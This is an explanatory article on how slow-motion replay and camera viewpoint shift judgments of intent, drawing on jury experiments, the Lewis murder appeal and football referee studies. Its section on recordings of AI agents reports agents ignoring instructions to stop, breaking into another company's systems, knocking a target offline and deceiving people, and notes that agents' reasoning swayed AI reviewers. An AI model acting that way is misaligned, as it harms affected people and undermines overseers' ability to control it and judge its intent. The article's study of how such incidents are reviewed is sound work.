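# Slow-motion replay and camera viewpoint as biases in judging intent from video

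## What does a viewer do when judging intent from a recording?

People who watch the same act at different speeds or from different camera positions can disagree about whether it was deliberate. Psychologists have studied this with slowed-down footage of crimes and football tackles, filmed police interrogations, and video from police chest cameras. Courts and sports referees rely on such recordings to decide what someone meant to do. More recently, people who review what an AI system did while it controlled a computer have also begun to rely on them for this purpose.

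Suppose a corridor camera records a two-second collision in which one person's shoulder hits another's and a cup falls. A reviewer has to label the collision "deliberate" or "accidental". The footage shows who was moving faster, whether either person turned, and when the cup fell, but the reviewer has to infer intent from the movements, the outcome, and her own beliefs about how people walk when they mean to hit someone. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, video can likewise help juries establish when someone reached for a gun, but they can never be completely sure of the person's intentions.

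### What people mean by "intentional"

To infer intent, a viewer needs some idea of what counts as intent. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Judging Mens Rea* (the legal term for a guilty state of mind), took their answer from experiments that Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe published in 1997. Malle and Knobe asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody performed an action intentionally. The students mentioned a desire for some outcome, a belief about what the act would lead to, an intention to perform it, and awareness of performing it, though no single student listed all four.

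A further experiment added skill as a factor. In it, 132 students read a story in which David flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends go to the cinema. When David wanted to go and knew that tails meant going, 81% of readers agreed that he had tried to get tails. But only 3% said he got tails intentionally when he had no control over the coin, compared with 76% when the story made him an expert at landing it on the side he wanted.

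In the corridor example, this means the person wanted the contact or something it would bring, believed that walking on would cause it, decided to walk on, had enough control over his path to make contact, and knew at the time what he was doing. A two-second clip is much better evidence of some of these than of others. His gait may show that he controlled his path, but it mostly will not show what he wanted.

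The definition seems to be widely shared. Chandrashekar repeated Malle and Knobe's first study with 46 and then 817 people in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, and again found high agreement between raters. Participants gave higher ratings on average when they took the actor's perspective than when they took an observer's, so perspective can affect ratings even without a camera.

People who share a definition of intentional action can still reach different verdicts. When Malle and Knobe asked participants whether each of 20 described behaviours was intentional, they largely agreed on 13. For each of the other seven, between 27% and 63% said "intentional". Malle and Nelson attribute the split to ambiguous evidence, which left people unable to tell whether what they were looking for was there. Many real collisions are presumably just as ambiguous, and the way a video is presented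 could probably sway viewers most in such cases.

### Intentional, premeditated, voluntary, blameworthy

Studies and news reports often use "intent" for several judgments that can come apart.

An act is premeditated if the person thought about it and decided on it beforehand. Rob Owen, a law professor quoted in WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*, distinguished between a defendant who thought about the act in advance and one whose intent arose in the course of the action. A walker who sees a rival coming and drops his shoulder in the last half second acts intentionally but without premeditation. The difference can decide a defendant's sentence. In an American murder trial described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*, the defendant, Lewis, had shot a police officer two seconds after the officer appeared at a door.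 Nobody disputed his guilt, but the jury had to choose between panic and premeditation. It found premeditation, which made the death penalty possible; otherwise the maximum sentence would have been life in prison. The newspaper's description of that choice largely leaves out the possibility that Lewis meant to fire but had not planned to.

"Voluntary" has the least settled meaning of the four words. Malle and Nelson observe that in American legal usage it is often a synonym for "intentional", as are "purposely", "knowingly" and "willfully". Research on confessions uses it more narrowly, for a statement that the suspect makes freely and not because of police pressure. A man who signs a confession after hours of threats signs it intentionally, because he knows what he is signing and means to sign it, but he does not sign it voluntarily in this narrower sense.

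Blame is an evaluation, and it can be heavy even when the harm was unintended. Malle and Nelson discuss an English case in which Mrs Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letter box and lit it. She claimed she only wanted to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town, but two children died. Of 20 groups of students who discussed a version of the case, 16 concluded that she had not killed the children intentionally, though few people would call her blameless.

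A person can also plan an act and then do it by accident. Malle and Nelson gave 72 students a story about Joan Edmonds, who decides to annoy a colleague with a phone call at six the next morning. In one version she makes the call. In the other she dials her mother first, and a switchboard error connects her to the colleague. On a scale from 0 to 7, readers blamed her for the deliberate call at 5.7 and for the accidental one at 1.5. They blamed her for the plan almost equally in both versions (5.3 and 4.9). So readers can judge a person's plan separately from her act, at least when a story describes both plainly, as video seldom does.

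Blame can, however, influence judgments of intent. Knobe and Burra, in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, conclude that people ascribe an intention based on what they believe about the person's mind, but that whether they call an act intentional depends in part on whether they think it morally good or bad. Malle and Nelson warn that anger at a person makes their behaviour look more intentional. One remedy they propose is to have different people judge blame and intentionality. They tried this on only 14 people, using stories about someone who fires a gun at either a bull's eye or a tethered horse. Those who rated blame gave 1.6 for the bull's eye and 4.4 for the horse, while those who rated intentionality gave almost identical scores for both. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but the result is a reason to check, in any study, whether the same people rated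 both blame and intentionality.

### What the experiments asked

The best-known slow-motion experiments, published by Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse in 2016, cover two of these judgments. According to *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018), viewers of a filmed shooting judged premeditation, and viewers of a hit in American football judged whether it was intentional. Popular accounts conflate the two as "greater intent".

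Spitz and colleagues showed tackles to elite football referees and asked whether there was a foul and which card it deserved, but did not ask about intent. We can't tell from a red card whether the referee thought the tackle was deliberate or only dangerous. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, avoided this problem by asking separately about every incident how heavy the contact was, whether it was deliberate, and what the punishment should be.

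*Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) defines intentionality as acting with the goal of producing a specific outcome. Viewers rated statements such as "The officer intentionally broke the car window" from 1 to 7. In one experiment they also rated blame and deserved punishment on separate scales. In another, people eligible for jury duty in Illinois decided whether to indict an officer, and their intent ratings only weakly predicted those decisions. Those who read the police report and watched body-camera footage saw more intent than those who only read the report, but they were less willing to indict on three of the four charges.

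In the experiments on filmed interrogations, viewers judge whether a suspect confessed voluntarily. A camera effect on those judgments is a reason to suspect a similar effect on judgments of intent, but it does not measure that effect.

### A shift in judgment and an error

What the whole literature calls bias has a simple form. The event stays the same, the presentation changes, and the verdict moves with it.

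Playback speed is the easiest part of the presentation to measure. The speed factor is the playback speed divided by the recorded speed, so at 0.25x a two-second collision lasts eight seconds on screen. Spitz and colleagues slowed their clips to 0.25x, which increased the average length from 3.08 to 12.32 seconds. Mather and Breivik also used 0.25x but kept every clip at six seconds, so their slow clips covered only 1.5 seconds of play. Clips with the same speed factor can therefore show quite different amounts of context.

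Camera position is harder to quantify. Turner and colleagues explain its effect partly by visual salience, which is how strongly something in the picture draws the viewer's attention. A body camera points away from its wearer, so the wearer may appear only as a pair of hands, or not at all. The wearer is often the focal actor, the person whose intent the viewer has to judge.

Turner and colleagues staged a bump much like the one in the corridor and filmed it simultaneously with a body camera on one of the actors and a second camera three metres away. In the version with female actors, viewers of the body-camera clip rated the bump 2.79 out of 7 for intent, while viewers of the second camera's clip rated it 3.58. Both groups watched the same six seconds, so the difference in ratings came from the camera viewpoint.

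The gap between the two groups does not show which was closer to the truth. Turner and colleagues allow that body-camera footage may make viewers too lenient, or that a camera showing the actor in full view may make them too ready to see intent. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the person intended from a source other than the two videos, and nobody has such a source for most real incidents.

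Some staged clips are an exception. Later in the same series, actors tipped over a cup or kicked over a bin, plainly on purpose. Viewers rated these acts at 6.40 for intent when they saw the whole actor and at 4.97 when a chest-level camera hid the actor's limbs. Because the acts were deliberate, the lower rating was less accurate. But a view that lowers every rating would be more accurate for accidents and less accurate for deliberate acts, so this result does not show that either camera is more accurate in general.

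Football researchers have tried to get around this problem by comparing referees' decisions with those of a panel of senior colleagues. In Spitz and colleagues' data, referees matched the panel 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% in real time, a difference that could be due to chance, but their sanctions were harsher in slow motion. The two findings are compatible. For example, if the panel gives a tackle a yellow card, six out of ten referees might agree at either speed, while the other four give no card in real time and a red card in slow motion. Agreement is 60% in both cases, but the player's chance of being sent off rises from zero to 40%.

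The panel's decision is another human judgment, not the truth, and Spitz and colleagues' panel had watched the clips at both speeds. Officials in Mather and Breivik's study matched that study's panel about 55% of the time at either speed. Mather and Breivik state that there is no ground truth for such decisions.

### Recordings of AI agents

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and commands. People can review its work mainly through a session replay or a trace. A session replay is a recording or reconstruction of what happened on screen. Like any video, it can run slow or fast and can leave things out of the frame. A trace is a time-stamped log of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls (requests to other programs) and actions. It may include reasoning text, which is the intermediate steps the model writes out before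 acting or answering.

People go to these records when something has gone wrong and they want to know whether the agent meant it. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, a director of AI safety at Meta gave an agent control of her personal computer, and it nearly wiped out her email inbox "while ignoring her instructions to stop". A replay of that session could show her messages and the deletions that followed. The viewer would still have to infer whether the agent registered the messages and carried on anyway or never registered them, which is the same kind of inference as the one about the shoulder in the corridor.

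Several such inquiries took place in the summer of 2026, after agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why. Anthropic, another developer, searched 141,000 transcripts of its own tests for similar incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company later found one the search had missed, and wrote that the model had "accidentally" knocked its target offline by giving it another machine's network address. By writing "accidentally", Anthropic made a judgment about intent, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute was more reserved about an agent that had deceived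 real people during a test. According to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures*, the institute could not yet establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In Malle and Knobe's terms, the institute lacked evidence of awareness.

These investigators read logs and transcripts, often with help from other AI systems, so the agents' own reasoning could influence the analysis in a way that has no counterpart in a silent video clip. METR's chief scientist, quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, said that this reasoning often swayed the AI models that he and his colleagues used for the analysis. No known experiment has shown people the same agent session in different forms and asked them about intent, so any implications of the video research for such reviewers are still predictions.

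Blame needs separate treatment here too, because it may belong to someone who does not appear in the recording. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the Hugging Face agents "rogue" for this reason. They argue that an investigation that concentrates on the model's behaviour and overlooks the test environment's design and management's decisions risks giving the company a defence.

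## Does slow motion make an act look more deliberate?

In experiments published in 2016, Caruso, Burns and Converse found that people who watched a shooting or a football tackle in slow motion rated it as more intentional than people who watched it at normal speed. The researchers named this the slow-motion intentionality bias. According to Chicago Booth, they first noticed it in sports replays, where violent collisions often seemed worse in slow motion than in real time. Three years before their paper came out, a man sentenced to death in Pennsylvania had unsuccessfully made much the same claim about the footage of his crime.

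### The film in the Lewis trial

The man was John Lewis, whose trial depended on whether he had acted in panic or with premeditation. The courts knew him as Lewis Jordan. Justice McCaffery set out the facts in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's opinion in *Commonwealth v. Jordan* (2013). On 31 October 2007, Lewis was robbing a Dunkin' Donuts shop in Philadelphia at gunpoint when a police officer, Charles Cassidy, opened the front door. A surveillance camera recorded what followed, with the time shown on the picture. At 10:30:29, Cassidy was at the door and Lewis glanced over his shoulder towards him. At 10:30:31, after taking a few steps towards the officer, Lewis pointed his gun. He shot Cassidy in the forehead and fled, stopping only to pick up the officer's revolver.

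Lewis pleaded guilty to murder, which left the jury to decide the degree. First-degree murder in Pennsylvania is a "willful, deliberate and premeditated killing", and Lewis's defence was that he had fired in a "panicky reaction". Pennsylvania courts hold that a person can form the design to kill in a fraction of a second, so two seconds was long enough in principle.

Prosecutors first played the tape at normal speed, stopping often so an eyewitness could explain the images. They then played it in slow motion without stopping. They showed it at normal speed for a second witness and in slow motion again during their closing argument. While deliberating, the jurors asked to see the tape again, and the judge let them watch both versions.

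On appeal, Lewis argued that the slowed tape made the interval look longer than it was and so created "a false impression of premeditation". The prosecution answered that the two sides disagreed about what his movements meant, and that slow motion let the jurors see exactly what he did just before and after the shot. It added that the jurors had watched both versions and knew how little time had passed. In closing argument, the prosecutor had conceded that the crucial portion took two seconds, but argued that this was enough time for Lewis to see the officer and act on purpose.

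The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and the death sentence. When it considered the tape, it asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, a standard that leaves judges a lot of room. It found he had not, because the jurors knew that one version was slowed down, the elapsed time was on the screen, and the prosecution had repeatedly pointed it out.

McCaffery relied on an earlier Pennsylvania case, *Commonwealth v. Hindi* (1993), in which the defendant asked to show a tape in slow motion. He hoped to prove that a car had hit him during a confrontation, which the driver denied. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court accepted the refusal only because the jury had seen enlarged stills from the same frames. The appeal court also listed ways to keep a slowed tape from misleading jurors: explain its purpose to them, show the tape at regular speed as well, and let the other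 side comment on any distortion.

In one case, slow motion can settle whether a car touched a man, if the frames show it. In the other, viewers must infer from Lewis's movements whether he panicked, and slow motion changes the pace of those movements, which is part of the evidence. The ruling in Lewis's case also assumes that jurors who know the true duration and have seen the tape at normal speed will not get a false impression from the slow version. Caruso, Burns and Converse tested both parts of that assumption.

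### The shooting and the tackle

Their first four experiments had 1,610 participants. Three experiments used surveillance video of a real shooting, according to the University of Virginia's *Study video evidence may be misleading*. Quartz's *Researchers say slow-motion videos can make us think alleged criminals are guilty* describes the footage as an attempted robbery in which the robber shoots a store worker, so it is not the film of Cassidy's death. In the first experiment, participants acted as jurors, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to watch at regular speed or in slow motion. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should differ only in playback speed, apart from chance.

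People who saw the slow version were more likely to feel that the robber had acted wilfully and deliberately and had intended to kill. They also felt that he had had more time to assess the situation before firing. On a scale from 0 ("almost no time at all") to 100 ("quite a lot of time"), viewers of the slow clip gave an average of 69 and viewers of the regular-speed clip gave 55, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*.

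The scale measures how sufficient the robber's time to decide seemed to viewers, not how many seconds they thought had passed. A viewer could correctly report that the robber had three seconds and still answer 69, because she thinks three seconds is plenty for deciding whether to shoot. This matters for any attempt to correct the bias with a clock. The 14-point gap also does not measure how many extra seconds viewers thought they had seen. Caruso, Burns and Converse concluded that this feeling of extra time accounted for part of the increase in perceived intent. Other researchers have proposed different explanations for the rest.

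The researchers also showed participants a prohibited helmet-to-helmet tackle from the National Football League. According to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, viewers rated whether the player was trying to do it, had planned it, and had an opportunity to avoid it. Slow motion again made the act look more intentional. The tackle involved no gun, robbery or dying victim, so the effect cannot depend on those features of the surveillance film.

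The three tackle questions measure different things, though. Trying is close to the ordinary sense of "intentional", and planning is closer to premeditation. Having the opportunity to avoid a collision implies neither, since a careless player may have had ample time to avoid a hit he never wanted. If slow motion mainly makes viewers feel that the player had more time, the effect should appear most directly in their answers about avoidance, and higher answers there would be weak evidence that viewers changed their view of what the player wanted.

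### From single viewers to simulated juries

The most quoted result of the work concerns juries, which the researchers simulated from the answers of individual viewers. They took the people who had watched the shooting at regular speed and drew twelve at random to form an imaginary jury. If all twelve had favoured first-degree murder, the jury counted as unanimous. The researchers repeated the draw 1,000 times, then did the same with the people who had watched in slow motion.

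First-degree murder was the unanimous verdict of 150 slow-motion juries, compared with 39 regular-speed juries. That is 3.85 times as many, which is why Chicago Booth's announcement said slow motion produced "nearly four times as many juries". The University of Virginia's "more than three times" fits the same counts.

It would be easy to conclude that slow motion made each viewer four times as likely to find premeditation. The real shift was much smaller, because requiring twelve people to agree magnifies any change in what each one thinks. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose each juror has a 0.80 chance of voting for first-degree murder. If the jurors vote independently, the chance that all twelve do so is 0.80 multiplied by itself twelve times:

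0.80¹² ≈ 0.07, or about 7%

Now let each juror's chance rise to 0.90:

0.90¹² ≈ 0.28, or about 28%

If each juror's probability of voting for the verdict rises by one-eighth, from 0.80 to 0.90, a unanimous verdict becomes about four times as likely. This assumes 12 jurors who vote independently, which gives a ratio of (0.90 / 0.80)¹², or about 4.1.

The same arithmetic run backwards gives a rough estimate of what share of individual viewers favoured first-degree murder. If jurors are independent random draws, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 imply that about 76% of regular-speed viewers did, since 0.76¹² is close to 0.039. For slow-motion viewers, 150 in 1,000 implies about 85%. The fourfold difference in unanimity therefore corresponds to a shift of about nine percentage points, or roughly one extra initial vote for first-degree murder on an average jury of twelve (10.2 instead of 9.2).

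One extra vote could still matter a great deal to a defendant, but how much depends on deliberation, which the simulation did not cover. The researchers wrote of jurors who would "begin the deliberation phase ready to convict". Nearly all the other simulated juries (961 of the 1,000 at regular speed and 850 in slow motion) began divided. Real juries that start out divided argue, and some of them change their minds.

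If the initial majority on a jury always prevailed, the estimated shares of 76% and 85% would lead to first-degree verdicts from about 957 in 1,000 regular-speed juries and about 996 in 1,000 slow-motion juries, a difference of about 4%. If a single holdout always blocked the verdict, slow-motion juries would reach it nearly four times as often as regular-speed juries. Actual juries presumably fall somewhere between these two rules. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the claim in Chicago Booth's headline that slow motion makes juries "more likely to convict", because no juries deliberated and the simulated verdict concerned only the degree of murder.

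### Showing the clock and showing both speeds

Lewis's jurors had a clock on the screen. Caruso, Burns and Converse tried the same remedy by telling their participants how much time had really elapsed. The effect persisted even with a timer on the screen, according to Scientific American, though Chicago Booth reports that it became weaker. Caruso said slow-motion viewers "still felt the actor had more time to act", although they knew the true duration.

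The court in *Jordan* was probably right that the jurors knew the shooting took two seconds. Knowing this would have protected them against time overestimation, the mistaken belief that a slowed-down event originally took longer than it did. It would have protected them less against the sense that two seconds is a long time, which is the kind of impression the 0-to-100 scale measures. People who have watched a man turn, walk and raise a gun over many seconds of screen time may find it hard to picture the same movements as a reflex, even if they know how long the shooting took.

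The prosecution's other safeguard was that the jurors had watched the tape at both speeds. Caruso, Burns and Converse tested the effect of watching both versions in four further experiments with 2,737 participants. Viewers who saw both showed a smaller bias than those who saw only the slow version, but they still saw more intent than those who watched only at regular speed. Speaking to WTTW, Caruso related this finding to the argument that seeing both versions had kept Lewis's jury free from bias.

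These partial corrections also suggest that the extra intent people see in slow motion is at least partly a mistake. Added detail can't explain the whole effect, and the rest most likely comes from losing track of the true pace. People who watched both speeds saw every detail in the slow version, yet they gave lower ratings than people who saw only that version. Showing the elapsed time also reduced the effect without removing any detail. The prosecution in the Lewis case still had a reasonable point that slow motion shows detail. Slow-motion viewers may have noticed a deliberate hand movement that others missed, in which case their higher ratings were partly better informed.

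The part of the effect that remains after these corrections is harder to interpret. It could be leftover bias or a real gain from seeing more, and there is no independent record of what the person intended in either the robbery film or the tackle.

The experiments undermine the court's reason for thinking that the slow version was harmless, but they don't show that it decided Lewis's case. The jurors had a good deal of other evidence against his account of panic. They heard about five earlier robberies in six weeks, during which he had become more aggressive. Several employees described the last of these, six days before the murder, when he fired a bullet into a shop floor and threatened to kill anyone who tried anything. The jurors might well have chosen first-degree murder after seeing the tape only at normal speed.

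In May 2016, a few months before the research appeared, a majority of Pennsylvania's Supreme Court approved another slow-motion video in *Commonwealth v. Cash*. It did so because the jurors had also seen the video at normal speed, the slow clip was clearly marked, and the trial judge had told them not to let the reduced speed inflame their passions. In a concurring opinion, Wecht (2016) rejected any blanket rule for or against slow motion and asked trial judges to weigh each video's usefulness against the prejudice it might cause.

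Wecht was mostly worried about gore. He wrote that slowing a video down can accentuate images so disturbing that they become unfair to the defendant, and he was reassured that the slow clip in *Cash* was no more graphic than the original. Under this test, a judge could admit a slow-motion clip of a shove in a corridor without hesitation, because it wouldn't shock anyone. But slow motion changed what viewers thought of a football tackle, which is hardly gruesome either.

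Another possible remedy is to warn jurors. Rob Owen, the law professor quoted by WTTW, told the ABA Journal that researchers should study whether an express instruction about slow motion could reduce or remove the bias, just as judges already ask jurors to guard against racial bias. The instruction in *Cash* would not have served this purpose because it was about passion, and a calm juror can still feel that the defendant had plenty of time. Owen also thought that defence lawyers should argue against the use of slow motion and consider calling one of the researchers as a witness.

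### How far the results reach

The eight experiments had 4,347 participants in total, a large number for work of this kind, but they covered only a narrow range of filmed events. Adding participants makes it clearer how playback speed changes opinions about a particular robbery or tackle, but showing how the effect varies between events requires many clips. Slow motion could make some acts look less deliberate. For example, if a man in a corridor stumbles just before his shoulder hits someone, viewers may miss the stumble at full speed and see it plainly at 0.25x.

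The participants also differed from jurors in ways that could matter. Quartz reports that the researchers recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They imagined being jurors, but they did not sit through a trial or discuss the case with eleven other people, and nobody's life depended on their answer. In a courtroom, a defence lawyer can tell jurors that the slow version exaggerates the time available, as the court in *Hindi* recommended, which might shrink the effect. Repeated viewing might enlarge it, and Lewis's jurors watched the slow version at least three times, the last during their deliberations. So it is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate the effect in real trials.

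Owen qualified his concern with "assuming the study can be replicated". The three experiments with the surveillance video agreed with one another, but the same team ran all of them. In a direct replication, an independent team would show the original clips to new participants and ask the original questions. No published replication of this kind is known as of October 2026. The nearest independent tests are the football studies by Spitz and colleagues and by Mather and Breivik. Both used trained viewers and different footage, so they test whether the effect extends to other people and events, but a failure to find it there would not refute the original result.

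## Do trained referees show the same effect?

The 2016 experiments tested people with no special training. Elite football referees judge collisions for a living, so slow motion might sway them less. Two research teams have tested this. Spitz and colleagues found that referees gave harsher cards when the video was in slow motion, but Mather and Breivik found no overall rise in cards or in judgments that an act was deliberate.

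### Harsher cards

Spitz and colleagues invited 139 professional referees from five European countries, and 88 took part online. They watched 60 silent clips of tackles, half at real speed and half at quarter speed, and saw each tackle only once. One group saw in slow motion the tackles that the other group saw at real speed, so the tackles themselves could not explain a difference in decisions between the two speeds. After each clip, the referees had ten seconds to decide whether there had been a foul and whether it deserved no card, a yellow card (a caution) or a red card (which sends the player off).

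The panel of senior colleagues had given 36 of the tackles a yellow card, 18 a red card and six no card. Referees' agreement with the panel on cards hardly depended on playback speed. BioMed Central's press release, *Slow motion playback makes football referees harsher* (2018), wrongly presents the agreement figures as the accuracy of decisions about whether a foul had occurred. The panel had judged only four tackles fair, too few to analyse the foul decisions.

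Referees nevertheless gave harsher cards in slow motion. According to KU Leuven's press release, *Slow motion makes football referees more likely to give a red card* (2017), they gave a red card to yellow-card tackles 20% of the time, compared with 10% in real time.

To measure the shift across all 60 tackles, Spitz and colleagues used an ordinal model, which is designed for answers that have an order but no fixed distance between them. The model places each decision on a hidden scale of severity, with one cut-off between no card and yellow and another between yellow and red. It estimates how far slow motion shifts decisions along that scale, while accounting for differences in how strict the referees are and how bad the tackles are. The estimated shift was 0.90, with a standard error of 0.21, which means slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher card by about 2.5 (e^0.90).

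Odds are hard to picture, but the published estimates can be converted into probabilities for a typical referee and a typical tackle:

| Panel's decision | Playback | No card | Yellow card | Red card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | Real time | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| No card | Slow motion | 28% | 69% | 2% |
| Yellow card | Real time | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Yellow card | Slow motion | 6% | 81% | 13% |
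| Red card | Real time | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| Red card | Slow motion | 1% | 37% | 63% |

Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. The chance of a red card for a yellow-card tackle roughly doubles, as it does in the raw figures. The raw percentages are higher because they include unusually strict referees and unusually bad tackles.

The table also shows that the effect on agreement depends on the tackle. Slow motion moved referees towards the panel's decision when the panel wanted a red card, and away from it when the panel wanted no card. For yellow-card tackles, estimated agreement stayed at 81%. A researcher could therefore conclude that slow motion makes referees more accurate after testing mainly red-card tackles, or less accurate after testing mainly no-card tackles.

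The panel had watched the clips in slow motion as well as at normal speed, which may have made its decisions harsher. Referees who watched in slow motion would then tend to agree with the panel because they shared its bias. Spitz and colleagues answer that seeing both speeds reduces the bias, and that agreement was not significantly higher in slow motion. The first answer is incomplete, because lay viewers who saw both speeds still showed some bias. But the problem affects only the accuracy figures, because the finding that referees gave harsher cards for the same tackles in slow motion doesn't depend on the panel's decisions.

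In BioMed Central's press release, Spitz says slow motion can "increase the severity of a judgement of intention", making the difference between a careless tackle (no card), a reckless one (yellow) and one with excessive force (red). But a red card alone does not show that the referee thought the tackle was deliberate. Spitz also says that courts can no longer use slow-motion footage. This was not true in Pennsylvania, where the Supreme Court had approved a slow-motion video two years earlier.

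### No overall rise in "deliberate"

Mather and Breivik asked about intent directly. Eighty of the 100 officials who handle matches in England's top two divisions judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues that they were unlikely to have seen. The on-field referees had treated 20 of the incidents as ordinary fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences.

For each incident, an official watched two six-second clips in a row before judging the contact, the intent and the sanction. The clips were both at real speed, both in slow motion, or one of each in either order.

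The proportion of "deliberate" answers was 0.538 after two slow clips and 0.563 after two real-time clips. This difference is in the opposite direction to the slow-motion intentionality bias, and it could easily be due to chance.

The study found no significant effect, and its data were precise enough to rule out a large one. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about seven percentage points fewer "deliberate" answers in slow motion to about two points more. This result would be surprising if slow motion had raised such answers by five points on average.

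The effect of slow motion varied with the type of incident, which the average does not show. Slow motion lowered all three scores for yellow-card incidents, so officials were less likely to call the contact heavy or the act deliberate, and they chose milder sanctions. The scores tended to rise for red-card incidents and ordinary fouls. Differences this large between the three groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.006 for intent).

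Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion sharpens the distinction between yellow-card and red-card offences, perhaps because officials can examine the contact more closely. But if slow motion raises scores for ordinary fouls and lowers them for yellow-card offences, it also blurs the distinction between those two. If officials could tell offences apart more clearly in slow motion, they should also have agreed more with the senior panel, but agreement was practically the same at both speeds. The analysis also treated the wide and tight shots of an incident as separate incidents, which may make the pattern look more certain than it is.

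The trials with one clip at each speed tested whether officials can disregard slow motion once they have seen it. If they can't, seeing the slow clip first might affect how they see the next one. The order of the clips made no significant difference to judgments of intent or to sanctions, but officials rated the contact as heavier when the slow clip came first.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because officials saw a slow clip in both orders. If a single slow viewing makes an act look more deliberate whether it comes before or after the real-time clip, the two orders would give equal results and both would be biased. Detecting this would require comparing both orders with the trials in which officials saw only real-time footage, but the published test compares the two orders with each other.

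### Why the studies may disagree

Spitz and colleagues measured sanctions and not intent, but this can explain at most part of the conflict between the studies. Mather and Breivik's officials also chose sanctions, and these were no harsher on average in slow motion. The conflict is clearest for yellow-card incidents, where slow motion doubled the rate of red cards in Spitz and colleagues' study and led to milder sanctions in Mather and Breivik's.

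A researcher who slows a clip down can keep either the event shown or the screen time constant, but not both. Spitz and colleagues kept the event constant, which gave referees four times as long to look at it in slow motion, so the harsher cards might be due to the longer look and not the slower movement. Mather and Breivik kept the screen time constant, so their slow clips left out most of the build-up and aftermath.

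At the 2026 World Cup, a video review cancelled a Norwegian goal against England because Erling Haaland had pushed Elliot Anderson to the ground as a corner kick came in. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou, who study the ethics of AI in football, point out in Western News that the review did not appear to include the two players' jostling just before the push. A slow clip centred on the push might well miss that jostling, which a six-second clip at real speed could include.

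The missing footage could have hidden a bias in Mather and Breivik's study. If the real-time clips showed a player charging in from a distance, or his opponent writhing on the grass afterwards, this may have made the act look worse and cancelled out an increase caused by slow motion. The build-up could also have had the opposite effect if it made a tackle look like an honest attempt to win the ball. Playing a short real-time clip four times in a row would match a single slow clip in content and screen time, although it would add repetition.

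The referees in Spitz and colleagues' study answered after one viewing, while the English officials always saw a second clip, which may have corrected some of their first impressions.

The "elite officials" were also a mixed group. Of the 80 English participants, 49 were assistant referees, whose main job is to help the referee from the touchline. Bauch, Leyhr and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty kick or not?*, cite research on 54 professional officials in which referees and assistants were each more accurate at their own kind of decision. Assistants might therefore respond differently to slow-motion tackles, but the published comparison does not separate them from referees.

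Finally, the statistical methods differed. Spitz and colleagues modelled each decision individually, while Mather and Breivik compared average answers for each clip, partly because they considered models of individual decisions hard to interpret. Each average came from only about ten officials, so the scores for individual clips were noisy. The raw data from the English study are public, so other researchers could analyse them with an ordinal model to see how much the choice of method matters.

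None of these explanations has been tested. The only direct measurement so far of trained officials' intent judgments is evidence against a general slow-motion bias, while findings on whether slow motion affects their sanctions are contradictory.

### Finding the foul

Slow motion is more clearly useful when officials have to work out what happened. In *Does slow motion impact on the perception of foul play in football?* (2017), Spitz and four co-authors tested referees at three levels of expertise with clips of corner kicks and open play. The referees made a technical decision (such as no foul, free kick or penalty) and a decision about cards. They matched an expert panel's technical decisions in 67% of slow clips and 56% of real-time clips.

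The improvement came mainly from corner kicks. Many players push and hold each other at a corner, and slow motion probably makes it easier to find the one who committed the foul. Slow motion did not affect the accuracy of decisions about cards. That analysis only counted decisions that matched the panel's, so it could have missed a shift towards harsher cards like the one the later experiment found.

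Vater, Schnyder and Müller (2024), in *That was a foul!*, varied the viewpoint as well. They rebuilt 18 match scenes as computer animations and projected them on a large screen for ten amateur referees. The referees saw each scene from three distances (5, 15 and 25 metres) and three angles (between the two players, 45 degrees towards the defender, and 45 degrees towards the attacker). They were equally accurate from all three angles, though they felt less certain at 25 metres than at 5 or 15.

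With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of angle. It also measured how accurately referees identified fouls, fair play and dives, so viewpoint could still affect how deliberate a foul looks. Mather and Breivik's data are the best evidence on that from football. Half the officials saw wide shots and half saw tight ones from a different position, and the two groups' judgments of intent did not differ significantly.

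The same ten referees also watched the original footage, both as an ordinary broadcast view and as slow-motion close-ups. They did best with the close-ups, mainly because they were better at spotting dives, where a player pretends to have been fouled. Although a dive is an attempt to deceive, this isn't clear evidence that slow motion helps people recognise intent, because the referees may only have seen more clearly that nobody touched the player. Vater and colleagues also changed zoom and speed together, and always showed the animations before the real footage, so the advantage may not come from slow motion.

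### The rule on replay speed

The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of football, has had to choose a policy on replay speed while this evidence was incomplete. It tells video assistant referees (VARs) which speed to use. A VAR watches the match footage and can recommend that the referee review certain decisions, including those about goals, penalties and red cards.

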